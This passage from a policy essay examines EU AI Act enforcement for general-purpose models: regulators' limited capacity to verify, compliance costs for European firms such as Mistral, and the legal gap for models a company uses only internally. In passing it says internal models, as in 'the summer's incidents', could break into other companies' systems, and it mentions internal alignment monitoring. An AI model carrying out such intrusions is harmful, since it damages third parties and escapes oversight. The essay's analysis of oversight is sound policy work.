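The best reply to the letter is that a regulator does not have to check everything. Tax authorities audit only some returns, but the risk of an audit and a penalty still keeps many people honest. The Commission can test models and fine companies for misleading answers. This will work only if companies think a check is reasonably likely, which is doubtful while the AI Office has so few specialists and has announced no evaluation. By early October, people within the EU had already criticised the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement, according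 to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The evidence so far supports the letter's point about verification. The AI Office has had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents than they volunteered. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would help but would need more staff than the Office has now.

### Whether European companies pay for little gain in safety

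*Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, October 2026), an open letter from European scientists and entrepreneurs, warned EU leaders that Europe was falling behind in AI. Its first priority was "Simplification over Suffocation". Applied to the model rules, this argument is strongest for a company like Mistral, which probably has a model above the threshold but much less money than its American rivals. Suppose compliance costs €4 million a year. That is 0.02% of a €20 billion turnover, but 0.8% of a €500 million one.

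Critics can add that the most capable models are American, so Mistral, a European company, may be paying proportionately more to examine a less dangerous product. This is a reasonable objection about cost but a weaker one about safety. Mistral publishes its models' weights, which is a good reason to test them carefully before release, even if a better model exists elsewhere.

Few European companies face the safety duties. Most have only the first-tier duties, and small teams have produced some of the best training summaries. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. There is no good evidence yet that she is right, or that the model rules have held European developers back. The shortage of capital and computing power, which the open letter also describes, is probably a bigger obstacle than the rules.

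The disadvantage would shrink if other countries adopted similar rules. In September, the Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, OpenAI called for binding national safety rules, which Euronews described as a reversal (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). A company that asks for binding rules may still dislike the EU's version, but it can hardly argue that all binding rules go too far.

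### Models that companies use only internally

A developer can use its most capable model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model can write the company's code, run its experiments and, as the summer's incidents showed, break into other companies' systems. According to recital 97 of the Act, the duties in the EU's model rules apply "once" a model has been placed on the market.

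*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two ways the Act might still cover an internal model. First, a company might place the model on the market by building it into an AI system for its own use. Second, a court could interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to include making a model available within the provider's own business. The first is closer to the Commission's guidelines, which already count internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, while the second stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

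Recital 97 gives the Commission some support because it excludes models that a company uses before launch for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also writes code for finished products has another purpose. But both interpretations still require a connection to the EU market, which is hard to find if only engineers in California use the model.

Suppose a company uses a very large model internally for eight months, then trains a smaller model on the large one's answers and sells only the smaller one in the EU. If the law treats them as separate models, the AI Office receives a Model Report on the smaller model and may learn very little about the larger one, although the larger one is more capable of a serious cyberattack.

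The Commission can reply that it expects companies to manage risks from the start of the main training run, and that the Code covers internal use. This answer works reasonably well for a model the company plans to sell in the EU, though the full report may not arrive until launch. It does not work for company A's larger model, which the company never intends to sell.

California addresses this problem more directly by requiring regular summaries of risks from internal use. OpenAI's November account of its safety practices also treats internal use as a separate stage, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. The AI Office could ask companies for the same information. But Article 91 lets it demand only what it needs to assess compliance or what the Scientific Panel has requested, so a company could object that the rules don't apply to a model outside the EU market.
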